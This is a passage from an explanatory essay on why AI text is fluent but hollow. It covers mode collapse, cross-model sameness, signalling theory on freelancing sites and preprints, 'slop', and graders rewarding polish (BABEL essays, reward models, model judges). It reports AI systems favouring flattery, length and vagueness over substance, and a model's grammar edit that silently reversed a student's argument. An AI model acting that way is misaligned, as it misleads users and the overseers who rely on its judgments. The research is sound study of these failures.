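Next-word prediction slightly favors the usual answer, and training on approval turns that into a strong preference. Among equally good answers, this training has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, two such answers with initial probabilities of 60% and 40% end at 69% and 31%. If α is five times β, they end at 92% and 8%.

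Collecting more ratings won't help, because the bias comes from the raters. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a remedy that requires no training. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), instead of asking for one joke about coffee, you ask for five with their probabilities and draw one from the list. In creative writing, this method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. The gain may come from asking for many answers at once rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for many answers without probabilities works about as well or better. With up to 100 answers to a set of simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 93% with the plain request and 78% with Zhang and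 colleagues' original prompt. Either way, the trained model can still give less typical answers when prompted differently.

### The same answer from different models

If models learn what is typical from much the same web, models from different companies should give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, using top-p sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 1. They converted each answer to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how similar pairs of answers were. A pair with the same meaning scores 1, and unrelated answers usually score between 0.1 and 0.2.

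In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." In the best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared it to a river.

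These figures exaggerate the sameness. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated answers are too weak a baseline, since any two answers to one request share a topic and a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some effect remains. Time was also one of the least varied of 12 topics, but the river did recur in other models, appearing in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 of them.

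Neither team collected answers from people, so we don't know how many human writers would also have chosen a river. The cause of the similarity is also uncertain. It could be similar web text, raters with similar tastes, or training on text that other models wrote. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination by AI-written text as possibilities but don't settle the question. Sameness isn't always a fault, either. Two good answers about rice *should* agree, and a familiar answer is a problem only for a reader who wanted something particular.

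### Before and after preference training

Comparing a base model with later versions of itself is a better way to separate the two views. The base model should already have the faults that come from prediction, while those that come from training for approval should appear or grow in later versions.

Base models already produce text that is plausible locally but makes no sense overall. The Llama base model that drifted from George W. Bush to a convention on plant varieties had received no training on ratings. The argument about birthdays also applies to base models, so false details can arise without raters too. For overconfidence, the evidence points to later training. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the base model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but the match became much worse after later training.

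Most of the narrowing also seems to come after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues followed the open model Tülu 3 through its stages of training. By the end of preference training, its answers to a direct request had about 24% of the base model's diversity, while its answers to a request for a list with probabilities kept about two thirds. Some of the loss came before preference training, when the model was learning to imitate example answers.

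Imitation doesn't have to make a model's output less varied, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that it can reduce or increase variety, depending on the model and the data. The choice of examples may matter a great deal. In *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that developers usually pair each prompt with a single answer, which may be the most common or the best-rated of many good ones. They show that keeping several randomly chosen answers preserves the variety, whereas keeping only the highest-scoring ones can permanently narrow a model's output.

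Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features of wording that slow human readers down, such as rare word pairs, stacks of three or more nouns, and nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"). They then machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps the meaning roughly the same but replaces unusual wording with common wording, so if a feature becomes rarer, the model that wrote the text had a plainer alternative.

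The study tested three versions of Olmo 3, a small open model: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one trained to reason. For rare word pairs, the effect was small or absent in the base model, larger in the instruction-following model, and as large in the reasoning model as in leading commercial models. All nine leading or near-leading models tested also used more rare word combinations than human writers did.

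This is a problem for the prediction view, because a model that reproduced typical text would use no more rare word pairs than people do. Recent models seem to combine familiar ideas with unfamiliar wording, and the unfamiliar wording appears after the base model is trained. The origin of "not X but Y" is still an open question. *Artificial Epanorthosis* suggests that both web text and preference training contribute, but its comparison of human writing with tuned models can't separate their effects, as the paper acknowledges.

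### A style that saves tokens

Rater approval doesn't obviously explain the odd wording either, since raters have tended to reward longer answers and these features mostly shorten text. Clark and colleagues suggest a third source, training on mathematics and code, in which a program checks the result and nobody has to understand the text that led to it. Reasoning models write a great deal of this text before they answer, in limited space. Dropping optional words and packing nouns together saves tokens without lowering the reward. This could explain the odd wording if the habit carries over into the answers people read.

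To test part of this idea, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had two correct wordings, usually one shorter than the other, such as "she said that he left" and "she said he left". People use both, but tend to keep the "that" when what follows is hard to predict. The reward included a length penalty and, in some runs, a KL penalty.

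Without the KL penalty, any length penalty made the model choose the short form almost every time. The shift was more gradual with the KL penalty. The model also began to drop "that" in phrases this training didn't include, such as "sure that". Of four unrelated kinds of sentence, only one changed, and only without the KL penalty.

The experiment shows that pressure for brevity can produce a habit that spreads a little, but this may not have happened in commercial models, whose training is far larger and mostly secret. The Olmo results are consistent with this explanation, because the reasoning version had the strongest effects, but that version differs from the others in more than the length of its reasoning. Whatever the cause, developers seem able to reduce the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of hard-to-read features.

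## The view that readers rely on polish that no longer shows quality

Until recently, writing a clear and well-organised page took some time and some knowledge of the subject, so a reader could reasonably infer both from the page. A language model can produce such a page in seconds. On this view, the problem comes more from how people read than from how models learn to write, because readers still take polish as evidence of work and knowledge that may not be there.

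### What a polished application used to prove

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence argued that employers can learn something about a worker from a qualification even if the studying taught the worker nothing, as long as able people find it easier to get than less able people do.

Suppose a polished job application takes a capable writer one hour and a weak writer five. Either of them would work up to three hours for the better chance of getting the job that a polished application brings. Then a new tool writes the application for anyone in six minutes.

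| | Capable writer's net gain | Weak writer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 3 − 1 = +2 hours | 3 − 5 = −2 hours |
| With the tool | 3 − 0.1 = +2.9 hours | 3 − 0.1 = +2.9 hours |

Without the writing tool, only capable people send polished applications, so an employer who sees one can be certain that a capable person wrote it. With the tool, everyone sends one. If half the applicants are capable, the chance that a polished application comes from a capable person is then 50%, which the employer knew before reading it. Polish therefore no longer helps the employer identify capable applicants, though the applications may be as good as before.

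The change can be gradual. If a fifth of the weak applicants have the tool, 83% of polished applications still come from capable people, and if three fifths have it, 63% do. Any tool that lets a weak writer produce a polished application in less than three hours has the same effect, even if the writing still takes some work.

In this example, polish stays perfectly informative even though employers reward it and applicants aim at it from the start, because faking it would take a weak applicant more effort than the reward is worth. Strathern's version of Goodhart's law would lead you to expect polish to fail as a measure as soon as employers rewarded it, but here it fails when faking becomes easier.

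The old signal was also unfair to some people. Writing time depends on how well you know the language as well as how well you'd do the job, so an excellent engineer writing in a second language might need the five hours and look weak. The tool corrects that misjudgment.

The argument so far applies to text that people read to judge its writer. Someone who asks how long rice keeps doesn't care how hard the answer was to write, but usually can't check it and has to decide whether to believe it partly from how it reads.

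### Easy reading and the Dr. Fox lecture

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe text that is easy to read. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often. The usual explanation is that text that is easy to read feels familiar, and familiar claims are more often true.

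The effect was small, and it came from colour contrast rather than prose style. Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) came closer to testing prose style by replacing simple words in pieces of writing with longer ones. Readers then thought the writers less intelligent. So if this psychology leads readers to overrate hollow text, it should do so when the text is smooth, like the polished answer about rice, rather than full of jargon.

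*The Doctor Fox Lecture* (Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, 1973) is the most famous demonstration that style can win approval for a talk without substance. The researchers hired an actor to play "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and coached him to give a talk on game theory in medical education. The talk was made up of double talk, invented words, non sequiturs and contradictions, with jokes in between. Three groups, 55 people in all and most of them educators or mental health professionals, saw it live or on video. Most of their questionnaire answers were favourable, and one person reported having read Dr. Fox's publications.

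The 1973 Doctor Fox study had no comparison lecture with real content, and its questionnaire didn't establish whether anyone felt they had learned something. For *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original video to students, who also rated the lecture highly. When asked directly, though, the students didn't believe they had learned much from it.

This result is narrower than the legend, but it still matters for anyone who uses ratings. The students knew the mathematics in the talk was empty, but they enjoyed the talk and the rating form recorded their enjoyment, so a university that picked its lecturers by these forms would hire Dr. Fox.

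### Cover letters when anyone can tailor them

The best field evidence on signalling comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used the site's records of about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored the proposals on nine criteria. Five measured tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the post and understood the task, and these counted double. The other four covered skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The study also used click records to measure the time between opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

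Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a job proposal could be a useful signal to employers even if it took only a minute and a half to write. Applicants who spent longer wrote proposals with higher scores, and this held when the researchers compared different applications by the same person. Among applicants who were hired, a higher score predicted that the employer would give them five stars. Employers seem to have known this, since a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher raised an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

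In April 2023 the site added a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it later averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among the tool's proposals, more time spent was now associated with a lower score. From late March 2024, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation was worth only as much as lowering the bid by about $15, and the score no longer predicted a five-star rating.

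This is close to Spence's theory, except that the employers had been paying for tailoring rather than polish. Even before ChatGPT, their estimated willingness to pay for the four general criteria, which include good English and a professional tone, was indistinguishable from zero. A freelancer can paste one polished letter into a hundred applications, so polish alone had never been strong evidence of interest in the job.

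Galdin and Silbert then estimated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In their simulation, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to have higher costs, so they struggle when they can compete only on price. Employers are about as well off as before, because they pay around 5% less for somewhat worse workers. These figures come from a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT, and nobody observed the shift.

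In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of an AI tool for writing cover letters, using 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's distinctive words matched those of the job post. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. Letters written without the tool also lost value, since employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. The correlation between hearing back and an applicant's reputation score on the site rose by 22%.

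Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, so the wage drop in the simulation hasn't shown up. But the simulation removes the signal completely, while freelancers used the tool for only about 17% of letters in this period. The overall figures also don't show whether abler people were losing jobs to less able ones.

These studies support the claim that polished, tailored text stopped showing quality, but they also show that employers didn't keep trusting it. The correlation dropped within a month of the launch, and it dropped more among employers who had hired recently. People who read dozens of applications and soon find out how the work turned out can learn from experience. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about rice doesn't get that kind of feedback, because not getting ill doesn't show that the answer was good.

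Employers may still be able to detect effort. Most people sent the tool's draft with little or no change. When the same person spent one standard deviation longer editing a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about two thirds of the average offer rate for letters written with the tool. This may be because people take more trouble over jobs that suit them, but employers may also have noticed something in the edited letters that a score for matching words wouldn't measure.

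### Complex writing in scientific papers

In science, complex writing used to be a sign of quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They measured complexity with the Flesch score, which is based on sentence and word length, and looked for signs of AI use in the abstracts. As a proxy for quality, they used whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

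More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication for papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance for papers with them. This pattern held on all three preprint servers. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference.

In the signalling example, polish that takes little effort should make the correlation vanish, not turn negative. It may turn negative because, among authors who use AI, those who rely on it most produce the most complex prose and also take the least care over the research. Freelancer.com's tool produced a similar pattern, with the highest scores going to the letters people spent the least time on. Reviewers may also mark a paper down because it sounds like AI. Kusumegi and colleagues make no causal claim, and they trained their detector on GPT-3.5 text, so the result describes an early generation of tools.

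The same study has evidence that the old signal was unfair. After scientists began using AI, they posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar scientists who hadn't, depending on the server. The increase was 43% to 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This is roughly what you'd expect if writing good English had taken the first group more effort and AI reduced that effort.

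### Essays that stop taking sides

Readers also use a text to find out what its writer thinks. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked. Of these, 28 had it write little or none of their text, and the rest relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who had no access.

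The experiment assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no opinion about money and happiness might be more likely both to have the model write their essay and to end up with a neutral one. So we can't tell from the experiment how much of the 68.9% the model caused. The experiment also used a model judge to identify neutral essays.

The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone. A writer who uses a model is also the first reader of its output, and these writers accepted text they knew didn't sound like them.

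A second part of the study avoids the problem of who chooses to use AI by comparing students' and models' revisions of the same essays. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student drafts about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and gave them to three recent models with the expert comments that the students had received before revising. To compare meanings, they converted each version to an embedding, the numerical representation that Jiang and colleagues used to compare answers. The students' revisions shifted the embeddings a little, in different directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and nearly all in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar.

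An embedding also reflects some differences in style, so distance alone doesn't prove that the meaning changed. The examples are more convincing. One student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars don't outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America isn't ready for them. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model asked for a grammar edit, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and kept the conclusion that America isn't ready. The new sentence is grammatical and smooth, but its reason now supports the opposite conclusion. A student skimming the edit for typos could easily miss the reversal.

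Professional readers face the same problem. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that a detector classed as human-written and one that it classed as AI-written. The reviews classed as AI-written had scores about a point higher on average and focused less on whether the work was clear or important. An organiser who mistakes such a score for an expert's opinion learns less about the paper than they think.

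### Workslop

*AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer et al., 2025) defines workslop as AI-made work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In a survey of 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States, about 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. These workers estimated that each case took them almost two hours to deal with.

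BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, ran the survey with a Stanford laboratory. Respondents relied on memory and had to recognise AI text, which they might have guessed from its emptiness. The survey also didn't cover how often colleagues had sent them empty documents before 2022, so it can't show an increase. It is decent evidence that many office workers are annoyed, but much weaker evidence for the two hours per case or any figure for lost productivity calculated from that estimate.

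This view is still plausible. Before AI, a colleague who wanted to avoid thinking about a problem had to send a short or visibly careless memo, and the recipient knew at once to send it back. Now the memo has headings and a summary, and the recipient may get to the third page before discovering that it has no substance, so the sender saves time partly by wasting the recipient's.

### When the signs fail for everyone

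*The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop* (So and Long, 2026) defines slop as a social condition in which AI text has become so common and so competent on the surface that people's old ways of judging quality and credibility no longer work. Whether a particular text does harm then depends on who made it, who reads it and why. This condition would explain why, on Freelancer.com, letters that people wrote themselves became less useful to them although the letters had not changed.

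So and Long are sceptical of software that tries to detect and filter AI text. They cite error rates above 60% on human writing by non-native speakers of English, though that figure comes from 2023 detectors. They think the ability to judge is what needs repair. Their paper presents a framework with no new data, but they propose studies that could prove it wrong, such as interviews with people who run content farms and an analysis of what LinkedIn users mark as slop. If slop is defined as a condition of society, the word no longer helps explain what is wrong with a particular answer.

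In *The unwritten and the unread*, the law professor Sag writes that only one of the 60 to 80 papers submitted to two academic meetings in the past year struck Sag as pure slop. But weak papers, and papers by people who hadn't read the literature, used to be easier to spot. Sag fears a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for what happens when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones. Buyers offer a price that suits the average car, owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the average gets worse. In the same way, if readers can't tell thoughtful writing from an imitation, they'll discount both, and fewer people will bother to be thoughtful.

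One response is to require something that is still hard to fake. STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, all submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI but should disclose how. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes with the author visible. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

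In Spence's terms, the talk replaces the paper as the signal. Someone who understands a proof can explain it in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't would need weeks to learn it. But viewers can't ask questions during a recording, so an author could read out a script that a model wrote.

STOC's organisers expect more mediocre papers, but they also say that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, likewise reports that work done almost entirely by AI, and good enough for the field's major conferences, is becoming more frequent. Such a paper has plenty of substance, but it no longer shows that its authors could answer a question about it, which used to be a safe assumption about anyone who had proved a hard theorem.

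It's too early to say whether the rules work. The previous two conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or more without any limits. STOC's list has 1,665 submissions. Nobody knows how many there would have been under the old rules, and the decisions aren't due until February 2027.

ICLR, the machine learning conference whose papers appear in both the complexity study and the review study, has chosen a different filter for 2027 and will limit submissions from people without a record in the field. In the previous round, papers with no ICLR reviewer among their authors were about half as likely to be accepted as those by programme committee members, even after the organisers had rejected a quarter of them without review. But many of them were excellent. Employers on Freelancer.com made the same switch when they turned to reputation scores.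 A track record is hard to fake, but relying on it puts newcomers at a disadvantage in both cases.

### Readers who prefer the AI version

The blogger spencerkier, in *Against slop(py judgment)*, objects that the word "slop" merges three complaints: who wrote a text, how much care went into it, and how good it is. A person can labour over a terrible novel, and a careless prompt can produce something useful. MINT Research's *AI Slop* points out that the standard definitions differ on this, since Willison's is about people imposing unreviewed text on others, whereas Merriam-Webster's is about low quality and AI origin. Sag gives an example from the legal scholars Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog that separates care from quality. Automatic reports of earth tremors take no effort but can be good for earth science.

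If people dislike AI text mainly because of where it comes from, they should like it better when they don't know its source, and often they do. According to spencerkier, three in five people who took a *New York Times* quiz preferred AI writing to human writing when the samples had no labels. A newspaper quiz doesn't control who takes part or ensure that the passages are typical, but there are also proper experiments.

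Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry and Is Rated More Favorably*, compared poems by ten well-known poets with ChatGPT imitations. In one experiment, 1,634 people guessed which poems were written by humans and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In another, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. They rated the imitations higher overall, but people rated a poem lower when told it came from AI. Some complaints about AI text must therefore be reactions to the label.

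Porter and Machery suggest that readers without much experience of poetry enjoyed the imitations because they were simpler and made their themes obvious, and that these readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for the incoherence of a machine. This explanation also fits the view that readers rely on polish. A blind test hides the label, but if readers overvalue polish, they should still prefer the polished version, so we can't use their preference to judge whether it's better.

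*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words that trained writers and AI models wrote in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the models worked from an ordinary prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages in blind comparisons, while other readers were divided. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts came to prefer the AI passages. The experts had evidently noticed something in the usual AI style that other readers missed. Their earlier preference wasn't prejudice against AI, because it reversed when the writing changed.

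But a passage in the style of a novelist has no facts to get wrong, so it tests literary quality rather than substance. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers et al., 2023) is closer to the question about rice. It took 195 medical questions that a doctor had answered on a public forum and put them to ChatGPT. Health professionals, who didn't know which answer was which, preferred the chatbot's in 79% of comparisons and rated its answers higher for both quality and empathy. This is good evidence against the idea that AI text only impresses people who know nothing about the subject. But the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, and the professionals judged overall quality without separately checking the facts. As with Lambert's two answers about sleeping better, the preferred answers had more of everything, so we can't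 tell how much of the preference was for the medical content.

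## Whether graders prefer polish to content

Researchers test whether graders prefer polish or content by giving them text that is strong in one and weak in the other. The best-known early attempt used essays with no content.

### Nonsense essays with top marks

Software has graded student essays since the 1960s. In 1966 its inventor, Ellis Page, distinguished the qualities a grader wants to judge, such as how well a student chooses words, from the features a computer can count, such as the share of words not on a list of common ones. E-rater, a program from the test company ETS, still worked in much the same way half a century later. It measured features such as the length and rarity of the words and the number and length of the paragraphs, then added them up, with weights chosen to match human graders' scores as closely as possible. A reward model also learns to imitate human judgments,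 but its developers don't specify which features to use.

*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes an attempt to supply the features without the meaning. In 2014, Perelman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates spent four weeks writing the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, which turns up to three keywords into an essay. E-rater gave 6 out of 6 to a BABEL essay containing the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

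Perelman submitted 38 such essays to a practice site for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for applicants to graduate school. Sixteen got a 6 and none got less than a 4. The scores listed in *BABEL Generator* follow length closely. The four shortest essays (481 to 536 words) all got a 4, while the other 34 (558 to 998 words) all got a 5 or a 6.

*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), a study from ETS, confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. E-rater gave most of the study's 106,239 BABEL essays a 4 or a 5. The researchers then trained a second program to detect such essays. It made no errors on about 41,000 test essays and flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real exams.

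The detector used the same features as the score, so E-rater had already measured what was odd about BABEL's essays. Their vocabulary was so rare that their values on that feature didn't overlap with the students'. But the scoring formula kept adding credit for rarer words, however rare they became. This is an extremal Goodhart failure, because a richer vocabulary went with better writing among real essays, but BABEL's essays were far outside the range where that was true.

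Perelman objects that the detector is unnecessary because students can't take the generator into an exam. But they can pad their essays and memorise long words. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. When ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in student essays with longer, rarer synonyms, 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Other ETS researchers, however, found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than people did. They suggested that some students had memorised long passages, which a person would recognise as off topic. In the real exam, people also grade the essays, and ETS sends an essay to an expert if the person's score and the program's differ widely, so a BABEL essay would probably have lost its high score.

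Newer graders are harder to fool with such crude tricks. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that a scoring system built on a large language model usually gave lower scores when text was repeated, and often gave off-topic answers the lowest possible mark. In contrast, two neural-network scorers tested in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) gave a BABEL essay 22 and 18 points out of 30.

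A grader that understands the topic could still overrate a certain kind of competent essay. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 20 Estonian school-leaving essays and then gave 19 of them full marks. Two human graders had given full marks only nine times between them across 764 student essays. No person graded GPT-4.1's essays, though, so they may have been excellent.

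### Changing one feature at a time

Training mostly compares sensible answers with each other, so its graders seldom have to recognise nonsense. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested graders on pairs of sensible answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, structure (such as a list), jargon, flattery or vagueness. In one pair about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer begins "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk." The vague one reads "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

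To make each pair, a language model rewrites an ordinary answer to add the feature, such as more jargon, and then rewrites the result to remove it. The graders compare these two rewrites and never see the original. Rewriting tends to change other things by accident, such as sentence rhythm, but because both versions have been rewritten, these changes should roughly cancel out.

The researchers made 100 pairs for each feature and gave them to four open reward models and three commercial models acting as judges. Three people also compared each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human choice. The study measures *skew*, which is how often a grader favours the version with more of the feature, and *miscalibration*, which is how often the grader disagrees with the human majority.

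The reward models gave the structured version the higher score in 89.5% of pairs. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The model judges were especially likely to favor flattery, choosing the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

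The reward models' preference for the structured version in 89.5% of pairs is poor evidence of a fault, because people favoured it about as often and disagreed with the models in only about 15% of those pairs. Length is a better example of a real difference. The reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people favoured it in 33.7%.

Correlations also show that people slightly disliked these features overall, while the reward models moderately favoured them. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

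The human comparisons used to train the reward models seem to be part of the cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of them. When only one answer was structured, people picked it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they picked it 54.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that reward models turn small tendencies in the data into much stronger preferences.

Skew can exaggerate a reward model's preference because it counts only which version scored higher, not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of only 0.18 points. If a reward model has learned exactly that lead, it gives the answer with jargon the higher score every time two answers are otherwise equal, so its skew is 100%. In training, a lead of 0.18 points would matter mainly between answers that were nearly tied on everything else.

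The pairs also don't always isolate the feature being tested. The study's example of a lengthened answer adds facts as well as words, including 30 minutes of daily exercise and a drop in cortisol. For length, the agreement figures imply that all three people chose the same version in only about one pair in six, so one changed vote would usually have reversed the majority.

Vagueness is the most important of the five features because a rewrite that removes specifics also removes content. A grader that scores the vague version higher is therefore rewarding less substance. The three human judges agreed with one another most often on these pairs, but all three were authors on the study and knew what it was testing. In the study's main example, one answer describes how researchers have taught dialogue systems to ask clarifying questions, while the other has headings such as "Diverse Applications"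 and "Ongoing Challenges" with little under them. The people chose the first and the reward model chose the second, though the headings may have influenced the model as much as the vagueness did.

### Training a grader to dislike a fault

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding comparisons in which the answer with the feature loses. To do this for jargon, they took existing pairs in which neither answer contained any, used a language model to add some to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner. After further training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with most of the change coming from two features.

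| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

We can be reasonably sure that the repair helped only for vagueness and jargon. It may have done slight harm for structure, where the reward models' scores already matched people's preferences and the new pairs trained the models to penalize something people like. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed, so the repair did little harm elsewhere. Its main limitation is that someone has to identify the fault first. A language model must also be able to add the fault on request, which is easy for jargon and harder for a subtly wrong argument.

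### Weak research ideas in grand language

Automated research systems can produce far more ideas than anyone has time to test, so their developers often use a model judge to pick the promising ones. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether such judges respond to the idea or to its presentation. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences and had a language model write 15 variants of each. Some variants change only the style, for example by adding a grand vision or an overconfident tone. Others change the content. A "hollow" variant loses its supporting detail, a "flawed" one gains a logical weakness, and an "enriched" one gains information. The rest combine both kinds of change, such as a hollow idea presented as a visionary breakthrough.

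Each judge gets three scores. The first is how many points its marks move when only the style changes, with an ordinary paraphrase as the baseline. The second is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher mark to the variant with better content. The third is the share of pairs in which it marks a sound idea in plain language above a weak one in persuasive language. The first score means little alone, because a judge that gave every idea a 7 would do perfectly on it and fail the other two completely.

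Four general-purpose models, judging directly, averaged 0.504 on recognising substance and 0.554 when polish and substance conflicted. The better variant has to get a strictly higher mark, so every tie counts as a failure and a coin toss is the wrong comparison for these figures. A judge could score 0.5 by marking the better variant higher half the time and giving equal marks the other half, without ever preferring the worse idea.

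The averages also hide large differences between judges. Each cell in the table gives the score for recognising substance, followed by the score for conflicts. The single-judge rows come from tests in which the judge saw no related literature.

| Judge | Judging directly | Told to consider style first | With a trained style detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.18 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
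| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.77 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.96 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.88 |
| Average over all tests | 0.504 / 0.554 | 0.551 / 0.571 | 0.759 / 0.899 |

Judges can score near zero for opposite reasons. Llama's marks moved by 1.35 points when only the style changed, so it was probably rewarding the grand language. In one test, OpenReviewer, a version of the same model with extra training in reviewing papers, scored zero on both measures. But its marks in that test hardly moved with style, so it was apparently giving almost every variant the same mark. Most of the judges were small open models, and the smallest one in the table did best, so we can't infer from these results how the leading commercial models would do.

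Telling a judge to consider the influence of style before scoring helped little on average, though it greatly improved Qwen3.5 27B and made DeepSeek V3.2 much worse. Ji and colleagues had more success with a separate small model, trained to describe an idea's style before the judge scores it. This detector might label a text verbose, estimate how far it departs from neutral writing, and instruct the judge not to reward the extra words. With the detector, the averages rose to 0.759 and 0.899.

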